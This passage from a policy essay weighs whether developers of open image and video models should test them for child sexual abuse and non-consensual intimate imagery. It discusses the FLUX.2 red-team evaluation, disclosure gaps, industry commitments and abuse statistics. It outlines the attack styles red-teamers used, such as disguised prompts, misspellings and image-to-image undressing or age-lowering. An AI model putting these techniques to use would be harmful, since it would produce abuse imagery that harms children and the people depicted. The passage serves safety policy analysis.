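Brooks objects mainly to proposals that set thresholds for acceptable risk. Brooks thinks many disclosure proposals are "trending in the right direction", though the details can still hurt small companies. On this view, a well-designed duty to publish is a tolerable burden.

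An exemption for small developers, the obvious compromise, would suit image models badly. An exemption based on model size would have excused Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had only 860 million weights but was one of the clearest cases for a test. According to NTIA, its training data included documented CSAM, and people could use the model to create more without modifying it.

A better answer is to make the tests cheap. FLUX 3 Image Klein, running at its usual speed on a mid-range graphics card, could generate images for 1,000 set prompts in less than two and a half hours. Judging the images would take longer, and testing for CSAM raises legal problems because producing the images can be a crime. But if a public body wrote the prompts and supplied the software, a university group could probably run a basic input-output evaluation. Tampering evaluations and outside audits would remain expensive.

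The testing requirement would be much harder to defend if it also applied to everyone who modifies a model. Spending an hour testing each adapter that users trained through Civitai in 2024 would take more than 200 people a full year, and most of that time would go to harmless art styles and cartoon characters.

### Lawful pictures made with the same abilities

A model that can generate a convincing image of a politician can be used for fraud or satire. Opponents of restrictions worry that safeguards strong enough to prevent the fraud will also prevent the satire.

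India's 2024 election shows how close harmful and beneficial uses of open models can be. Supporters of Prime Minister Narendra Modi and other politicians used open models to make synthetic videos that addressed voters by name. Observers feared that voters would not recognise them as synthetic. NTIA notes that at least some accounts after the election suggest that this fear did not come true and that the technology helped politicians speak to people in the country's 22 official languages.

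Lawful and abusive uses are hardest to separate when the material is sexual. Adults may lawfully make erotic art in many countries, and a performer may want to generate pictures of their own body. An image doesn't show whether the people involved consented, so a developer who removes nudity from the training data restricts the consenting performer as well as the abuser. Closed services have the same difficulty, but a user who dislikes one company's rules can currently use an open model instead.

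Standards also vary between lawful uses. Adam Chen, who leads the legal team at Black Forest Labs, says in the a16z interview that the company's customers have included makers of personalised children's books, while a video game studio may want blood and gore. A single legal limit on violent images that suited the book makers would obstruct the studio. The company says it focuses on removing clearly illegal content and gives customers tools to filter the rest.

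In the United States, some people who commented to NTIA argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, much as some courts have held that it protects open-source software. NTIA did not settle the question, but said that any restriction would need a constitutional analysis.

Supporters of a requirement can answer part of this by limiting the test to sexual images of children and of named real people, which leaves room for satire, horror and fictional adults. They can also point out that abuse silences people. NTIA found that NCII can discredit and undermine women who are leaders, journalists or human rights defenders, so a rule that prevented some of it would protect expression as well as limit it.

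But a narrow test becomes broad once it includes tampering. If a model can already draw naked adults, an evaluator who uses DreamBooth to teach it a real person's face will probably get NCII, even if the developer carefully blocked real names. A strict threshold on that result would push developers to stop their models from producing adult nudity at all. The argument from expression is therefore a serious objection to a pass mark that covers fine-tuned versions. A duty to run the same test and publish the result would not require developers to remove any lawful content, although bad publicity might persuade some to remove it.

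### The argument from competition with China

Another argument, which became prominent in Washington in 2026, is that burdens on American open models would leave the market to Chinese ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that most of the capable open-weight models already come from China. If American developers stopped publishing weights, some users abroad would choose Chinese open models over American closed ones, because open models are often cheaper and companies want to adapt them and keep their data in-house. Hedlin fears that some of these Chinese models would be more dangerous.

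Brooks adds that models reflect their developers' choices. Chinese censorship rules lead DeepSeek's models to avoid subjects such as Taiwan, and Brooks imagines an image generator that cannot parody Xi Jinping. Brooks also says certain Chinese teams omit many of the safeguards against NCII and CSAM that Black Forest Labs uses. Black Forest Labs competes with those teams for users, so it has a reason to stress the contrast.

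The argument is strongest against a ban or a strict threshold that only American developers obey. An abuser would download a Chinese model instead, so American companies would lose users without much abuse being prevented. Whether a government could apply the same rule to foreign models depends partly on enforcement. MacCarthy thinks it could, and compares the objection to the claim that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, a claim that has not stopped other countries from banning guns.

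The argument is much weaker against a modest testing duty. A few days of tests seem unlikely to decide which country's models the world uses, because price and quality matter much more. The video model MiniMax H3 reached 24 million downloads when no American testing law was holding back its rivals.

Hedlin does not use the argument against safety rules either. Hedlin writes that open-weight models will probably need a separate safety regime, and that the United States would find it easier to agree on common standards with China if both countries had advanced open models subject to them. Hedlin's main proposal is for the American government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open-weight models meet set criteria for performance and safety. Developers would have to pass a safety test to get the money, but could still publish their weights without passing.

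## The case for voluntary testing and public disclosure

The middle position, voluntary testing with published results, relies on developers' incentives to test rather than a legal condition on release. A developer that tests can win cautious customers, keep its models on distribution platforms, defend itself better in court and protect its reputation.

Test methods for image models are still changing, and a developer can revise a voluntary test with each release, whereas a legislature may take years to amend a statute. Voluntary testing also avoids the dispute over pass marks and lawful nudity. Its weakness is that developers can skip it, so its value depends largely on how many test without being forced to and how much outsiders can learn from what they publish.

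### The FLUX.2 evaluation

The most detailed example for image models is Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), which describes how the company tested FLUX.2, an earlier generation of its image models. It covers five open-weight releases: FLUX.2 dev, with 32 billion weights, and four "klein" models with 4 to 9 billion.

The company first filtered pornography and known CSAM out of the training data. For the CSAM it worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection charity that it had joined in March 2025, according to IWF (2025). It then fine-tuned the models several times to suppress prohibited content. To check whether this had worked, it had an outside company, Cinder, red-team the models, which means deliberately trying to make them produce prohibited content.

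Cinder tested early, intermediate and final versions of the models, so the developers could find remaining weaknesses while they still had time to fix them. It also ran the same tests on leading open models from other companies to help estimate the marginal risk of releasing FLUX.2.

The tests used nearly 4,000 prompts. Some asked for prohibited pictures outright. Others hid the request in an innocent scene, disguised it with scrambled spelling or indirect language, replaced banned words with things that look similar, or asked for several harmless features that together would make a prohibited picture. In the image-to-image tests, Cinder also gave the model one or more pictures and asked it to undress someone, make a person look younger, combine several people into one figure, or merge the pictures into a prohibited scene.

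Human labellers judged the results. To identify possible NCII, they considered whether the person was undressed and still recognisable. For possible CSAM, they considered apparent age, nudity anywhere in the frame, and other sexual or abusive features. They also noted how a model had avoided a bad result, for instance by ignoring the prompt or cropping the picture, which helped the company plan further fine-tuning.

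Black Forest Labs reports that its five models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Fine-tuning had reduced vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% from earlier versions. The klein models, which the company expected people to use most on their own computers, had the fewest. Further tests suggested that standard moderation could remove nearly all the remaining vulnerabilities, but only if whoever runs the model keeps the filters on.

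The company then released all five. FLUX.2 dev and the two larger klein models came with a non-commercial licence. The two smallest came with Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence that lets people use the model for any purpose.

### How much the figures can show

These results are useful, but they are all ratios, so they don't show how often attacks succeed. The company's chart compares each model with Hunyuan Image 3.0, the most vulnerable one in the test. Suppose half of the prompts worked on a rival model and one in 20 worked on FLUX.2. FLUX.2 would be ten times safer, but anyone who tried a few dozen prompts would probably still get a prohibited picture. The ratio would also be ten if the rates were one in 100 and one in 1,000, but FLUX.2 would then be much safer to release. Rivals that accept only text also faced only text prompts, so part of the difference may come from the mix of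 attacks.

More seriously, the evaluation did not directly measure whether the safeguards survive fine-tuning or adapters. Black Forest Labs acknowledges this. It expects the safeguards to raise the skill, data and computing power an abuser needs, which may well be true, but it gives no measurement. Kamachee and colleagues regard fine-tuned derivatives, more than the original models, as a major contributor to misuse. The most detailed voluntary test of an image model therefore left out one of the main ways people abuse such models, although OpenAI had already tried a fine-tuning test on its text model gpt-oss.

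Black Forest Labs also chose the tester and published the figures itself. Companies choose their own financial auditors too, but auditors follow common rules and sign their own opinions. Nothing suggests that the FLUX.2 figures are wrong, but outsiders have limited ways to check them. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry, for example, found no list of data sources for FLUX.2 dev, which makes it hard to judge how well the company filtered the training data.

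Black Forest Labs has used other outside testers. ActiveFence's *Scaling Safety for Text-to-Image and Image-to-Image Generation Through Red Teaming* describes hundreds of hostile prompts that its specialists wrote for FLUX models, and says the findings led to retraining. ActiveFence wrote the case study to promote its testing service, but the study still suggests that the company now uses outside testers regularly.

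### What the developers of ten video models disclosed

Kamachee and colleagues examined how much other developers disclose. They identified ten families of general-purpose open-weight video models, counting only models downloaded more than 10,000 times from Hugging Face in the month before 8 October 2025. They checked the models' technical reports and licences for five practices that could reduce sexual abuse.

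| Practice | Families whose documents mention it | Amount of detail |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering sexual content from training data | Wan 2.x | One sentence |
| Fine-tuning, concept erasure or resistance to tampering | None | None |
| Testing whether the model produces sexual content | Cosmos | At least a paragraph, on red-teaming for sexual content and CSAM |
| Staged release | None | None |
| Licence terms that mention NCII | Stable Video Diffusion, Stable Virtual Camera, HunyuanVideo, AnimateDiff-Lightning, Cosmos | Between one sentence and two sections |

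The documents for the other four families, LTX-Video, SeedVR2, CogVideoX and Mochi 1, mention none of these practices. The researchers wrote to all ten developers for more information and received one brief reply. CogVideoX's developers said they had filtered sexual content from the training data and tested the model for it, but did not explain how. No developer reported testing a fine-tuned version.

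The most common practice is to ban non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) in the model's licence. This is also the easiest option, since a lawyer can add the ban in an afternoon, but the developer has little chance of enforcing it against an anonymous user.

A developer may test a model without reporting it, or report it in a language other than English, the only language the researchers read. But the missing information matters even if the tests took place, because what the developers did publish is a poor guide to misuse. Alibaba reported filtering sexual content for Wan 2.x, which still became one of the most popular models for making sexual videos. Mochi 1's developer reported nothing, and Kamachee and colleagues found little sexual use of that model. Someone who used the developers' documents to choose the model less prone to sexual misuse would probably have chosen Wan 2.x.

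Video models are not unusual in this respect. RAND's review of 37 open-weight model families found similar gaps.

### The child-safety commitments

Developers can also commit jointly, so that none has to act alone. In April 2024 two nonprofits, All Tech Is Human and Thorn, which builds technology to defend children from sexual abuse, persuaded ten companies to adopt shared principles. *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (Polgar, 2024) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke, which runs an image-generation service, joined later.

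The companies promised to remove CSAM from their training data, to test throughout development, as far as the law allows, whether their models could produce it, and to report their progress publicly. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), Thorn's first annual progress report on all eleven companies, records what they had done by April 2025.

Some companies gave specific answers. Google said it had written more than 19,000 hostile prompts on child safety and evaluated over 700,000 model responses in 2024. Civitai said it had removed 282 models that it found could produce CSAM or other sexually exploitative images of children, and later restored 15 of them with safeguards.

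Other answers show gaps. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, had run only two trial rounds of red-teaming. Civitai did not yet test other people's models for this ability before hosting them. Mistral AI relied on Black Forest Labs' models for image generation but had not confirmed what safeguards they had against CSAM.

Portnoff and Simpson state that Thorn did not audit any of this information. Each company could answer a survey or link to a report it had already published, and those that answered could decide whether Thorn would list the promises they had not yet kept. On testing, the report includes such a list for Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral AI, but not for Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. The companies that agreed to closer examination therefore look worse than some that may have had similar gaps.

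The commitments also cover few of the most relevant developers. Of the companies behind the ten video families, only Stability AI signed. About a year after signing, it released Stable Virtual Camera in 2025 with a technical report that mentions no tests for sexual content. Stability AI publishes a separate company-wide safety report, so it may have tested the model without saying so in the model's own documents. Even so, someone deciding whether to host or use the model would have had to look outside those documents for any test results.

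Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a blog post about the first year, recommends more than most open developers now do. It argues that a company should give its open-weight models the same safeguards as its closed ones, including documented misuse tests, and invest in research on safeguards that withstand later modification. It also recommends outside evaluation, because internal teams can miss things.

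Thorn has tried to turn these principles into a common standard through the IEEE, an engineering body whose standards include Wi-Fi. In September 2025 an IEEE working group voted to send a draft recommended practice to ballot. Compliance would be voluntary, but customers could ask whether a developer follows it.

Even willing developers currently have no common test to use, so two careful companies could publish results that nobody can compare. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (Portnoff, 2025) lists a lack of standard test sets and legal uncertainty over red-teaming image and video models among the main obstacles. Meta told Thorn that federal law forbids creating CSAM even to test a safety system.

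### Whether the practice spreads

Black Forest Labs had unusually strong reasons to test. Its founding team worked on Stable Diffusion, and Brooks recalls in the a16z interview that a member of Congress asked the White House for export controls to stop that model's release. Kamachee and colleagues name the company's Flux models alongside Stable Diffusion as the main image generators behind the rise in realistic sexual deepfakes. Brooks also says the FLUX.2 results help show policymakers that a developer can be both open and responsible. A developer without a similar reputation to repair or political argument to make has much less to gain from publishing.

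Companies that buy or use models could put some of the missing pressure on developers, but the evidence for this is weak. Mistral AI had publicly committed to child safety but had not checked its supplier's safeguards. Individual users sometimes oppose safeguards. When Stability AI filtered adult content from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, many users complained or abandoned the model. Kamachee and colleagues report that the company appears to have resumed training on sexual content for its next major model, SDXL.

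Payment companies have had more success. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors and new regulations, Civitai banned models designed to reproduce real people's likenesses. Users then saved more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. The ban was partly a response to law, so it is not a clear success for voluntary action.

Liability could also encourage developers to test their models, even if the law set no standard for release. A 2025 Arkansas law allows the state's attorney general to sue the developer of an image generator used to make a deepfake if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. A record of careful testing would presumably help the developer defend itself, but any known faults in that record could be used against it. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to keep its results private or to test less thoroughly.

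Publishing has a similar disadvantage outside court. Kamachee and colleagues argue that companies avoid scrutiny by disclosing selectively, and that critics focus on those that disclose more. If so, developers are safer staying silent, and a few companies setting a good example will not change that. A legal duty to publish would remove this disadvantage because every developer would have to take the same risk.

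Brooks is open to disclosure rules, so the developer behind the most detailed voluntary evaluation is not committed to keeping disclosure voluntary. In the a16z interview, Brooks welcomes California's move from SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for some harms that others cause, towards disclosure in the later SB 53. Brooks does not endorse either bill.

The practice shows some signs of spreading. The video company Runway did not sign the commitments, but *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026) says the company's approach closely matches Thorn's principles. Runway's main video models are closed, however, so this shows little about open-weight developers. Adopting principles also falls well short of publishing results. In *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026), the computer scientist Ana-Maria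 Cretu notes that many companies support child-safety recommendations without disclosing which measures they use or how well they work.

The documents for Lightricks' first LTX-Video models reported no misuse tests and did not mention filtering the training data. Those for LTX-2.5 mention filtering but still report no misuse tests. This is a rough comparison from one company and doesn't establish a trend, but Lightricks had two years to start reporting such tests.

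Companies can also weaken their promises when keeping them becomes expensive. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that major AI companies consistently seem to set aside safety commitments that conflict with releasing a model. Its evidence concerns large companies' own safety policies, which deal with different risks. But developers of image models also face commercial pressure to release on time, and smaller companies may find a delay harder to afford.

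Voluntary testing seems to work best for well-known companies with business customers, and there is little evidence that it extends to other developers. Most of what developers have published so far may reflect testing that the more careful ones would have done anyway.

### Offering developers something in return

If reputation is too weak an incentive, a government could offer a stronger one. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes a trade with the leading American AI companies. The companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust liability when they cooperate on security threats. In return, each company that claims this protection would have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once those versions pass independent risk evaluations.

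The companies would gain legal protection for working together on safety and against theft and distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a more capable one). They might value this because, according to an article in Just Security, the law is unclear enough that company lawyers hesitate to let researchers contact their counterparts at rival firms about security problems. The protection would not cover harm that people do with the released models.

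Unlike the voluntary practices above, the plan would require a company that accepts the deal to pass an independent evaluation. A company that declined could still publish its weights untested. The plan's main purpose is to give developers an American alternative to Chinese models, so it would probably lead to more open releases as well as more tests.

It could also leave some companies with little reason to help their models pass. The Manhattan Institute observes that the leading companies do not open even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. A company that would rather keep its weights private could claim the antitrust protection and then make little effort to pass. The independent evaluators would need a way to tell a model that is hard to make safe from one whose developer has not tried.

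Others doubt that the companies should get an antitrust exemption at all. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. If existing law already allows most useful safety talks, the government would give up some protection for competition to get releases it could pay for directly, as Hedlin proposes.

For image and video models, the plan's main problem is that it offers the wrong reward. Antitrust protection is valuable to a few large companies that want to coordinate, but it means little to a small video studio and probably less to a Chinese developer. Free tests from a public body might attract more of these developers. Washington already has a voluntary review, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models.

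The FLUX.2 evaluation also shows that outsiders can test a model without the developer's cooperation. Cinder could test rival models because anyone can download their weights. A university, a public agency or a platform such as Hugging Face could do the same for every popular image and video model and publish the rates side by side, if the law allowed it. This would expose developers who don't publish their own results and reduce the disadvantage for those who do. But the testers couldn't start until the weights were released, so people would already have copies by the time the results were ready.

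## How much abuse open image and video models add

Supporters and opponents of a requirement mostly agree that people abuse open image and video models. They disagree about how much of it would happen anyway. Testing a new model before release prevents very little abuse if people could already make the same things just as easily. Testing is more valuable if the model would make abuse easier, more realistic or more common.

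To estimate marginal risk, researchers have to compare the harm that occurs after a release with the harm that would have occurred if the developer had kept the weights private. They can try to measure the first, but they can't observe the second, so they have to estimate it from what users did before the release, which models users prefer, and what users do when a closed service offers the same thing.

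### A marginal-risk assessment in six steps

The standard method comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, who adapted it from threat modelling in computer security. They applied it to NCII as follows:

1. **Identify the threat**, including who would carry it out and with what resources. For NCII, these are mostly individuals or online groups who make sexual images of people they know or of public figures.
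2. **Describe the existing risk without open models.** People used Photoshop to make such images long before AI image generators. By 2020, users of a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with older machine-learning techniques.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Social media platforms can remove the images, and the nonprofit Stop NCII coordinates removal across several platforms. But the older software already ran on ordinary computers and had spread widely.
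4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Someone can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and people with no special skill can then use the result. Closed models have safeguards that are harder to avoid. The authors also cite several real incidents involving open models.
5. **Consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.** Many image generators run on a phone or laptop, so the authors think that stopping their spread is generally not feasible. They consider it feasible to crack down on models tailored for NCII and on the distribution of the images.
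6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** One is that people will go on misusing models already released, even if future models have robust safeguards.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed "considerable marginal risk" for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), but they judged the marginal risk to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically. They also reviewed seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Their finding on NCII is hard to dismiss as hostility to openness, because the 25 authors include staff of Hugging Face and Meta, which have an interest in open models.

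But the finding is about open models as a group, compared mainly with Photoshop and other older tools, whereas a pre-release test evaluates one new model when many are already available. The first photorealistic open image generator could have a large marginal risk and the fiftieth almost none, even if both produce exactly the same pictures.

Much of the result therefore depends on the choice of baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow several baselines, including a closed release of the same model, and warn against assuming that closed models are safe. Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with any baseline. They add that a comparison at release can't show how much harm will follow, partly because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

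Kapoor and colleagues' framework leaves out the benefits of release and risks nobody has thought of yet, and they don't present it as a complete method for deciding whether to release a model.

### Which video models people use for adult content

Withholding an open video model would hardly matter if abusers found the others equally useful. Kamachee and colleagues provide some evidence on whether they do. They explored more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, but most gave no way to count models or videos, so they settled on six Reddit forums, Civitai, and a site that archives Civitai's models.

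The researchers searched for the names of their ten model families in three general Reddit forums and three devoted to adult content, each with over 100,000 members. On Civitai and the archive, they counted the models each search returned with the adult-content filter on and off, and took the difference as the number of adult models. They also counted finished videos on Civitai. They then calculated each family's share of the adult results and of the other results.

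| Model family | Reddit: other / adult | Models on Civitai and archive: other / adult | Videos on Civitai: other / adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 16% / 40% | 41% / 62% | 91% / 94% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24% / 46% | 9% / 8% | No figure |
| HunyuanVideo | 9% / 6% | 24% / 16% | 3% / 5% |
| LTX-Video | 11% / 0.5% | 3% / 6% | 6% / 1% |
| Mochi 1 | 4% / 0.2% | 14% / 0.7% | No figure |

Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounts for about 62% of the adult model results on Civitai and the archive, but 41% of the other results. It is the only family whose share of adult content is larger than its share of other content on all three measures. Kamachee and colleagues also describe Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video as disproportionately used for adult content, but each of these has a larger adult share on only one measure.

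Even for Wan 2.x, the result depends on what the researchers counted. On Reddit, Wan's share of adult content is two and a half times its share of ordinary content. But the two shares are almost equal for finished videos, which are arguably the closest of the three measures to actual use. Wan may dominate adult video on Civitai only because it dominates all AI video there.

Search results are a weak proxy for abuse in other ways. They count posts, models and videos that match a name, not how often people use a model or how many victims it affects. Some search terms also have other meanings. "Mochi" is a Japanese rice cake, which might explain why the model Mochi 1 has 14% of the ordinary results on Civitai and the archive but hardly any of the adult ones.

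Most importantly, much adult content shows invented people or consenting adults, so it is not NCII. Kamachee and colleagues studied adult content instead because searching for NCII would have raised ethical and legal problems, and because people usually make and share NCII in private. They assume that a model popular for one is popular for the other, which is plausible for realistic video, but they could not test it.

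Even if the assumption holds, a 62% share doesn't mean that Wan 2.x added 62% of the abuse. If Alibaba had kept the weights private, some Wan users would have turned to HunyuanVideo or another model, and others would have given up or made less convincing videos. Only the second group's abuse, plus any gain in realism or volume among the first, counts as marginal risk. The shares suggest that the models are not fully interchangeable, since users with different aims seem to prefer different ones, but the number who would have given up without Wan is unknown.

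### Adapters that imitate real people

Evidence from image models relates more directly to NCII, because many adapters exist specifically to depict a named person. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, examined the descriptions, tags and download counts of such files without generating any images. On Civitai, they found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", which people had downloaded about 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. About 80% of these models carried a LoRA tag.

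Not all the people depicted were celebrities in the usual sense; one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a separate sample of Stable Diffusion and Flux variants from Civitai and Hugging Face, the researchers identified 2,083 that imitated real people, and 96% of these depicted women.

These numbers show a large supply of tools for imitating people, but they don't measure how many people used them for sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and well under 1% "nude". The tags probably understate sexual use, because Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people and uploaders therefore had a reason to avoid those tags. But some people may have downloaded an adapter to make a harmless joke. Download counts also don't show how many pictures each person made, and the study excludes privately shared adapters.

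The timing is more useful for estimating marginal risk. Black Forest Labs released its first Flux models in August 2024, two years after Stable Diffusion. People who wanted to imitate someone already had thousands of adapters by then. The number of new celebrity models on Civitai jumped that month. By December, uploaders were adding almost 2,400 a month, and 44% of the Flux adapters on the site imitated real people.

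In Hawkins and colleagues' sample, Flux adapters that imitated people had about 722,000 downloads on Civitai after less than five months. Stable Diffusion adapters that imitated people had about 759,000 after more than two years. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The sample included only files whose names mentioned the model, and uploaders had less reason to mention Stable Diffusion when most people on the site used it.

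The jump is some of the best evidence, though not proof, that a new open model can add to an already large supply. Civitai was also growing, and other software for making adapters was improving. Some uploaders may have remade their old adapters for a better model, in which case the number of files grew faster than the number of people depicted. Counting the people who were first depicted after August 2024 would help separate these explanations.

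### More abuse or more detection

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) searches for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and assesses reports from the public. Its figures show AI-generated CSAM growing by 14%, 154% or 26,362% in 2025, depending on the unit counted.

The lowest figure is for all the realistic AI images and videos that IWF's analysts identified, 8,029 in 2025, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The middle figure, from IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), is for reports, each of which can cover many files. Reports with such material rose from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025. The highest figure is for videos alone. IWF found 13 in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). That increase is large in absolute terms too, but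 the percentage is so high mostly because there were so few videos in 2024.

In the first half of 2026, the latest period with figures, IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The count excludes videos (InternetUA, 2026, *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році*).

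The comparison is accurate, but 2025 seems to have been a low year for still images. IWF found 8,029 images and videos in 2025, up 14%, which implies about 7,000 in 2024, and nearly all of those must have been still images. If the counts are comparable, still images fell by more than a third in 2025 while videos rose sharply. At the pace of its first six months, 2026 would end with about 12,600 still images, almost three times the 2025 figure but about 80% above 2024.

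All these figures depend on how much IWF finds as well as on how much exists:

material found = material online × share that analysts find and recognise

The count rises when analysts search more places or get better tools, even if offenders produce no more than before. But IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* says that the line between AI-generated and other abuse material blurred during 2025. If analysts mistake more AI images for photographs, the count will understate the growth.

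Children's reports offer a partial check, because they don't depend on where analysts search. In the first half of 2026, a British helpline for under-18s received 420 reports of sexual images that the children believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* points out that some of these images may come from ordinary editing software. More children may also have heard of the helpline. Still, analysts and the helpline find out about abuse in very different ways, and both recorded rapid increases in 2026, so at least part of the growth is probably real.

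American figures show an even steeper rise. Kamachee and colleagues cite the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, whose tip line received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. But this category includes grooming guides written with AI as well as synthetic images.

None of these totals show how much of the material came from open models. Casper and colleagues found that modified open-weight diffusion models are the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM, which suggests that the share is large. However, they also say that the spread and use of open models are hard to track because people run them in so many places. Bengio and colleagues say that harms such as NCII are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited. The evidence shows a serious and probably growing problem in which open models play a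 large part, but it is too limited to attribute a number of images to any one release.

### What Grok shows about closed models

In late December 2025, people began using the image-editing feature of Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make NCII on a very large scale. Kamachee and colleagues report that at its peak Grok was generating 7,751 sexualised images an hour. This figure is not an average, because it comes from deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh's analysis of a single hour on 8 January 2026. "Sexualised" also covers more than nudity.

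The episode shows that private weights alone don't make a model safe. A company that controls its servers can block abusive requests, but it has to choose to. xAI had already chosen to let Grok make adult videos, which is unusual among leading closed video generators. OpenAI chose differently with DALL-E 2, and Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used that model to make NCII of particular people at scale.

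Opponents of a special requirement can reasonably conclude that a rule covering only open models would have missed one of the largest known episodes of AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and that an open model seems to add less abuse if a popular closed service of similar ability already produces these images.

How much less open models add depends on whether people treat them and closed services as substitutes, and there is little evidence on this. One version of Kamachee and colleagues' Reddit count, from before the surge, included Grok. Grok accounted for 12.7% of the adult-content discussions, well below its share of ordinary ones. Most of the adult discussion was still about open models, even though Grok already allowed adult video and needed no installation. So for at least some users, a permissive closed service did not replace open models.

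Grok seems an especially poor substitute for open models in producing CSAM, since offenders prefer models that run offline. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate may care more about convenience.

A closed substitute may also be restricted or withdrawn. According to an NBC News report that Kamachee and colleagues cite, X, Musk's social network, limited some of the images after a public backlash, although Grok would still make others. The owner could limit them further or switch the feature off. If a regulator had used Grok as its baseline in January 2026, an unsafe open model might have passed because it was no worse than Grok at its worst, and it would have remained available after Grok improved.

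The speed of the surge also suggests that ease of use matters a great deal. People with some technical skill had been able to make such images with open models since 2022. The change in late December was probably that making them took so little effort.

### If unsafe models are already available

Anyone who wants to make abusive images can already download a model that will do it, such as Wan 2.x or an early version of Stable Diffusion. Nobody can withdraw these models, so requiring developers to test new ones may seem pointless. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and give several replies.

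One is that small obstacles stop many people. Their main evidence comes from online piracy. Pirated films remain available to anyone determined to find them, but one study they cite concluded that removing links to pirated copies from search results increased legal sales by 11% to 14%. They expect obstacles to matter even more for NCII because many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school.

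The comparison with piracy is only partly convincing. Removing a link makes an existing copy harder to find, which testing a new model does not do for older ones. The piracy evidence therefore supports action by distribution platforms more directly than it supports testing by developers before release.

Unskilled offenders may also not need to handle a model themselves, since many use "nudification" websites and apps that other people build from open models. Kamachee and colleagues cite an analysis that counted more than 24 million visitors to 34 providers of synthetic NCII in September 2023. Once an app-maker gets around a safeguard, everyone who uses the app benefits. Safeguards in a model would therefore have to deter app-makers, who have money at stake and more skill than a typical teenager. Safeguards could still raise app-makers' costs or worsen their results, but the low skill of the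 final user is not a reliable guide to how much protection they provide.

Kamachee and colleagues also argue that early choices have lasting effects. LAION-5B, a public dataset of images with captions, appeared in March 2022. In December 2023, a researcher reported finding CSAM in it, and its publishers released a cleaned version in August 2024. By then, developers had trained models on the original, including versions of Stable Diffusion that people still use. People also make adapters, guides and easy interfaces for popular models, which make the models more useful and attract more users. If developers make the first good model of its kind safer, some of this work may go into a safer model.

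That seems right for a new kind of model, but it is less informative about later models of the same kind. Their effect depends on whether they are noticeably better or easier to use than the unsafe models people already have. Flux seems to have been better or easier to use, judging by the jump in adapters. An image generator that only matched Flux would probably add much less.

The argument from early adoption therefore applies more strongly to video than to still images. Open image generators have produced realistic pictures for years. Open video generators are still improving quickly, and people who want to misuse them still gain from better motion, longer clips and sound. The IWF's figures fit this pattern. Their growth in 2025 came from videos, although better detection could explain part of that growth.

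Switching to an untested foreign model is also easier for some offenders than for others. If nine of ten equally good video generators were very hard to misuse, a skilled offender would use the tenth with almost no loss. Casual offenders might find switching harder, particularly if the tenth model were less well known or harder to run. A requirement that covers most developers but not all might therefore reduce casual abuse while barely affecting the most determined offenders.

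### How small additions accumulate

The warning from Tse and colleagues that small increases add up over successive releases is more serious if the increases compound. Take an invented example in which ten developers each release a model, one after another. Each release increases the amount of abusive material that people can readily make by 10%. The law blocks any model that adds more than 15% to what was possible the day before, so all ten pass. Together they multiply the starting amount by

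1.1 × 1.1 × … × 1.1 = 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

The legislator might have rejected such an increase as a whole, but the baseline rises with every release.

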